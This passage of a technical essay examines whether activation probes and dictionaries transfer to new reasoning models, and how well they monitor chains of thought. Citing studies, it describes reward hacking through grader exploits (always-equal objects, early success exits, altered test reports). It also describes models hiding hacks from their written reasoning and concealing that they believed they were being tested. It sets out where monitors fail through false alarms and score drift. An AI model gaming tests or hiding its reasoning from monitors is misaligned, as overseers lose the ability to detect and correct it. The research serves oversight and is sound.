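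A simple case shows how reconstruction can be perfect while the features get worse. Suppose two perpendicular features have scores of 1 and 0 on French text, so the first is a clean French feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The same activation has scores of about 0.71 on each (ignoring signs), and the two new features add up to exactly the old reconstruction, but neither one represents French. In general, if the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1 and Q is a rotation, then

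(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so reconstruction can't distinguish W from WQ. Real dictionaries have less freedom than this, because the rotated version needs two active features where one used to be enough, and sparsity discourages that. The argument therefore shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features, but not that a rotation caused the damage in Pythia. Gupte and colleagues also trained each sequence of models only once.

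The opposite approach is to keep the dictionary and adapt the model to it. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a frozen dictionary into a model, so that later layers received its reconstructions instead of the real activations. They then trained LoRA corrections to bring the model's predictions closer to those of the original model. For Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of training removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss that the dictionary caused. In one test, correcting only the layer right after the dictionary achieved 88% of the improvement from correcting all later layers.

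Chen, Engels and Tegmark used dictionaries trained on the same models they adapted, so nobody knows how well adapting a reasoning model to a base model's dictionary works. They also acknowledge that the method changes the model under study, which is unacceptable for some applications. If only the layers after the dictionary are adapted, its features activate exactly as before on a given text. The later layers learn to compensate for the dictionary's errors, which improves the loss, but missing features are still missing and the dictionary describes the reasoning model no better. Adapting earlier layers can change which features are active, but those features then describe the adapted model instead of the one people use. Fine-tuning the dictionary is therefore the better choice for auditing a reasoning model.

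### A check for a new reasoning model

These results suggest the following order for checking a tool on a new reasoning model:

1. Compare paired activations. Run identical text through the old and new models, including some of the new model's own chains of thought, and compare activations at the layer and token position the tool uses. For a probe, also compare the average and spread of its scores. A large difference is a warning, but a small one isn't a pass. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer Shire and Kim tested, yet false alarms roughly tripled.

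2. Compare the frozen tool with a native one on the same examples. For a dictionary, compare reconstruction, and then check whether the important features still respond to what their labels describe. If the native tool is no better, refitting won't help.

3. Measure false alarms at the old threshold, using benign text like the text the probe will see in practice. Labeled positive examples are also needed to find out how many real cases the probe now misses.

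4. Test the effect if the tool is for steering, or if someone wants to claim that the model uses a feature. Add or remove the direction at several strengths, and compare the result with a random direction of the same size and with a native vector.

5. Use the cheapest repair that fixes the problem. A new threshold or steering strength costs the least, followed by new labels for the important features of a dictionary. For a probe, refit if labeled examples exist and realign if they don't. For a dictionary, fine-tune the old one before training another from scratch. After any repair, repeat the test that the tool failed, on examples that played no part in the repair.

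## What this means for monitoring models that reason in text

The obvious way to monitor a reasoning model is to read the reasoning it writes. Activation monitors are useful alongside this because the text can leave out what drives the answer. These monitors have to work on thousands of generated tokens, but most transfer tests have used short prompts. In one recent study, a frozen monitor worked well on text generated after reinforcement learning, but the update was small and the monitored behavior was usually visible in the text.

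### What the chain of thought leaves out

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's chain of thought on coding problems to look for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, even when the reader was the weaker model.

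Monitoring written reasoning depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the model did this less, because a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

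If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking hacking words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. A monitor that detects hacks only when the reasoning mentions them could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

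Some models may also be able to leave things out of their chain of thought without any such training. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well a model can control its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

An activation monitor might catch a hack that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, if the activations still show it. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that using a monitor to set a model's reward can make the monitor unreliable, including one that reads activations. In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, however, a probe that supplied the reward still worked as a monitor afterward.

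### Reading an answer before the model writes it

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the text can lag behind the activations. It studied DeepSeek-R1, a mixed reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, whose training also included reinforcement learning. Both models answered four-option questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve.

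The researchers cut each chain of thought off at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one.

Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, probably because no one token reliably contains the answer. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes instead, which learn which tokens to read. In the simplest version, with xₜ as the activation at token t,

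weight of token t = exp(q·xₜ) / sum of exp(q·xₛ) over all tokens s so far

score = sum of weightₜ × (w·xₜ) + b

The vector q determines which tokens count, and each possible answer has its own w. The probes were trained on MMLU questions, using chains of thought cut to random lengths so that the probes would work at any point in the reasoning.

On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answer were both highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed an answer. On the hard ones, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To summarize the difference, the researchers compared how fast the methods improve as the chain of thought progresses:

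rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of text-reader accuracy|

For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole chain and the text reader's rises from 0.45 to 0.95, the rate is |0.10 − 0.50|, or 0.40.

| Model | Questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy (MMLU-Redux) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
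| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Easy (MMLU-Redux) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Hard (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. By their measure, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is performative on easy questions and almost entirely genuine on hard ones. The contrast is much weaker in GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones.

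A rate near zero doesn't mean that the text reveals everything the probe can read, because a probe that was always 20 points ahead of the text reader would also have a rate of zero. Part of the gap on easy questions also comes from how the comparison was set up. The text reader had to wait for the model to indicate an answer, while the probe got credit for any correct prediction. An answer that the probe can read early doesn't mean that the model is hiding something, since a person who knows the capital of France also knows it before writing it down.

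The chain of thought still carried information about how sure the model was. In 215 of 522 responses to easy questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer was at least 90% throughout. These responses had 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This supports the view that these often reflect real uncertainty, but not the abstract's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's confidence shifts a lot.

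The probes were also accurate enough to use for stopping the reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use by 68% on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so the skipped text rarely changed the answer.

Boppana and colleagues trained every probe on the reasoning model it was used on, so their results don't show whether a base model's tools transfer. They tested transfer only between tasks. Probes trained on easy questions worked on hard ones in the same model, and further training on 20 hard questions hardly improved them.

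Attention probes may also be more fragile than the linear probes used in most transfer studies. In an invented example, a chain of thought has one informative token with q·x = 8 and 5,000 others with q·x = 0, so the informative token gets 37% of the attention weight. If training rotates the relevant part of that token's activation by 35°, about as much as distillation rotated the safety direction in Llama-3.1-8B, q·x falls to 6.5 and the weight to 12%. A linear probe reading that token would lose less than a fifth of its signal, while the attention probe would lose two-thirds of the token's weight before applying w. Good transfer by linear probes therefore may not extend to attention probes. Fitting an attention probe to DeepSeek-V3-Base as it reads DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then running the probe on DeepSeek-R1, would test this.

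### A monitor prepared before the hacking began

Researchers often build detectors for reward hacking using models that already do it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) look for signs of it in the activations of fine-tuned models as they generate text. In *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations*, Bergen and colleagues (2026) also trained probes on activations from models that hack. A detector like this can't be built until the behavior has appeared.

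In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prepare a monitor in advance. They started from GPT-OSS-20B, which they call the base model although it is already a reasoning model. The later model was a version that the UK AI Security Institute had trained further on programming problems, using reinforcement learning with LoRA for 360 steps.

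The program that graded the solutions had three flaws. A solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test process early with a success code, or alter the test report. The instructions described all three flaws and told the model not to exploit them. GPT-OSS-20B exploited a flaw in 5 of 1,995 responses, while simple pattern checks flagged 970 of the later model's responses to the same problems.

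Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 1,000 examples of reasoning and code for training the monitor. About half exploited a flaw, a quarter considered doing so but rejected the idea, and a quarter solved the problem without mentioning the flaw. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran these through GPT-OSS-20B and recorded the activations at one layer. The monitor is a small transformer that compresses all the activations so far into 128 numbers, the first of which is converted into a hacking score between 0 and 1. The monitor is also trained to predict its next set of numbers, which encourages it to track how the reasoning develops.

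They then froze the monitor and ran it on 553 responses by the later model. It separated hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUC of 0.995. When set to flag any response with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, it caught every hacked response and raised 14 false alarms. If about half of the responses were honest, as in the larger sample, the false-alarm rate was about 5%. Ten of the 14 falsely flagged responses contained passages about hacking, including one in which the model decided to cheat but never produced an answer. The monitor did better than a linear probe and a difference of averages fitted to the same examples.

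The experiment also separates the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained four monitors, one for each combination of text (Claude's examples or the later model's own responses) and activations (from the original or the later model). All four caught every hacked response, with similar numbers of false alarms. In this case neither change did much harm, so access to the later model would have brought little benefit.

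This is the closest published test to what a developer would want from a reused monitor, but it is easier than the real task. LoRA training for 360 steps probably changed the activations very little. The monitor only had to recognize three exploits that were named in the prompt, on the same kind of problem it was trained on. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the alarm rule as exploratory, so the perfect detection rate may partly reflect a threshold that suits these responses, though the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The people who designed the instructions for Claude had also read some of the later model's responses.

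The most important limitation is that the hacks were easy to see. The later model tended to write out what it was doing, and the labels came from pattern checks on the code and a language model that read the reasoning, so someone could have found these hacks without access to activations. The study doesn't test whether the frozen monitor can detect the silent hacks that became more common in Google's training run, and it doesn't compare the monitor with one that reads text. Some false alarms suggest the monitor partly responds to talk of hacking or failure. In one, it mainly flagged a passage where the model denied using an exploit.

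Testing the monitor on silent hacks, where the reasoning never mentions an exploit, would require labels based on the code alone. Some of these labels already exist, because the pattern checks didn't use the reasoning. A good start would be to select the silent hacks from the responses already labeled as hacked and measure how many the monitor catches.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the frozen monitor for steering. Whenever its score exceeded 0.5, they shifted the later model's current activation to lower the score. On 64 problems, this reduced detected hacking from 37.5% to zero. All 12 honest solutions that had passed the tests still passed, and two others also passed, but more responses ended without an answer. So a tool fitted before reinforcement learning can still change behavior afterward, at least when the update is small.

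### False alarms over a long chain of thought

A monitor that checks every token has many chances to be wrong. If each harmless token has a probability p of triggering an alarm, and errors are independent, then over n tokens

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor scored 1,190 of the 449,708 harmless tokens in Claude's validation examples above 0.7, or 0.265%. That rate would be low for a monitor that reads each prompt once, but high scores on harmless tokens add up over a long chain of thought. The table applies this rate to chains of thought of different lengths.

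| Length in tokens | Expected false flags | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 4 | 98.6% | Almost 0% |
| 5,000 | 13 | Over 99.99% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 27 | Over 99.99% | 92% |
| 30,000 | 80 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

An alarm triggered by a single flagged token would go off on nearly every response. Keeping false alarms to 1% of 10,000-token responses would require wrongly flagging only about one harmless token in a million. A rate that low is also hard to verify, because 95% confidence takes about 3 million harmless tokens without a false flag.

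Requiring 20 flagged tokens solves the problem of false alarms for short responses, like those in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test, which averaged about 1,600 labeled tokens. But the rule fails on long responses, because the number of false flags grows with length while the threshold stays at 20. Someone who checked the rule on short answers and then used it on a model that writes 10,000 tokens would get false alarms on almost every response.

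A monitor that flags one word of a harmless sentence will often flag its neighbors, so real errors aren't independent. If false flags always came in runs of 20, the same token rate would cause false alarms on about 19% of 1,600-token responses and 73% of 10,000-token ones. The observed rate for short responses is about 5%. A developer therefore can't predict how often the alarm will sound from the token rate alone.

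A small upward shift in scores after an update can make a token-by-token monitor useless, even if it would hardly matter for a probe that reads one position. Suppose the harmless tokens' scores follow a bell curve before the monitor converts them to a 0–1 scale. A false-flag rate of 0.265% then puts the threshold about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If reinforcement learning raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations, the rate rises to 0.64%. Over 5,000 tokens, the expected number of false flags goes from 13 to 32, and if errors are independent, the chance of reaching 20 goes from 5% to 99%. The AUC stays the same, as in the earlier examples.

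The scores also cannot be taken at face value. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to set their linear probe's threshold at about 14.75 to give it the same rate of false flags on the validation examples. Logistic regression converts that score to a 99.99996% probability of hacking, so the probe's probabilities were clearly far too confident, even on the model it was trained on.

Setting the threshold on complete responses is safer. For the 20-token rule, a developer can record the 20th-highest token score in each of many harmless chains of thought, then choose a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed. This accounts for errors that come in runs. Because the result depends on length, the developer should use harmless responses about as long as the ones being monitored, or set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. The threshold still needs resetting after each update.

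Most transfer results so far can't be used to predict how well a probe will monitor a chain of thought. Tsatsos, Duan, and Shire and Kim all tested probes on prompts, with one score per input. The answer position, where frozen probes transfer worst, occurs once in such a prompt, but a reasoning model may start to settle on an answer at many points in its chain of thought. Realigning the activations could help, though a map fitted to short prompts may not work 10,000 tokens into a response.

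### Monitors inside the laboratories

AI labs already use activation monitors on their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally people.

Because misbehavior is rare, a probe that takes little compute is more useful as a first filter than for making final decisions. Suppose 100 of a million responses contain misbehavior, and a probe flags 90 of them and 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,000 harmless responses, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. If a second reviewer catches 90% of the real cases among the flagged responses and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain, few enough for people to check.

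In a system like this, a fall in the probe's scores after an update is especially dangerous. If later layers only receive what the probe flags, they can't catch the cases it misses. Sending a random sample of unflagged responses to the second reviewer would help detect this, but at 100 cases per million, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one. Running known examples of misbehavior through each new checkpoint is a much more efficient check.

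Outsiders can't easily tell how often laboratories reuse a probe from one checkpoint on the next. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite studies, including recent work on probes for OpenAI's models and Gemini, showing that transfer depends on the behavior, the context and how the model changed.

Anthropic's newest interpretability tool is built from two copies of the model it is meant to explain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy to put an activation into words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers confirmed the audit findings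 with other methods.

This is a native tool, and the finding is a good example of what a text monitor would miss. Refitting the tool for every checkpoint means training two more language models, so developers have a strong incentive to reuse an old version. A reused version might fail in a way that is hard to notice, because its descriptions can be fluent even when they are wrong. The second model provides a partial check. If it rebuilds the new checkpoint's activations much less accurately than the old one's, the descriptions probably leave out something important. As with dictionaries, though, a good average score wouldn't show that the descriptions are right about the rare activations a safety researcher cares about.
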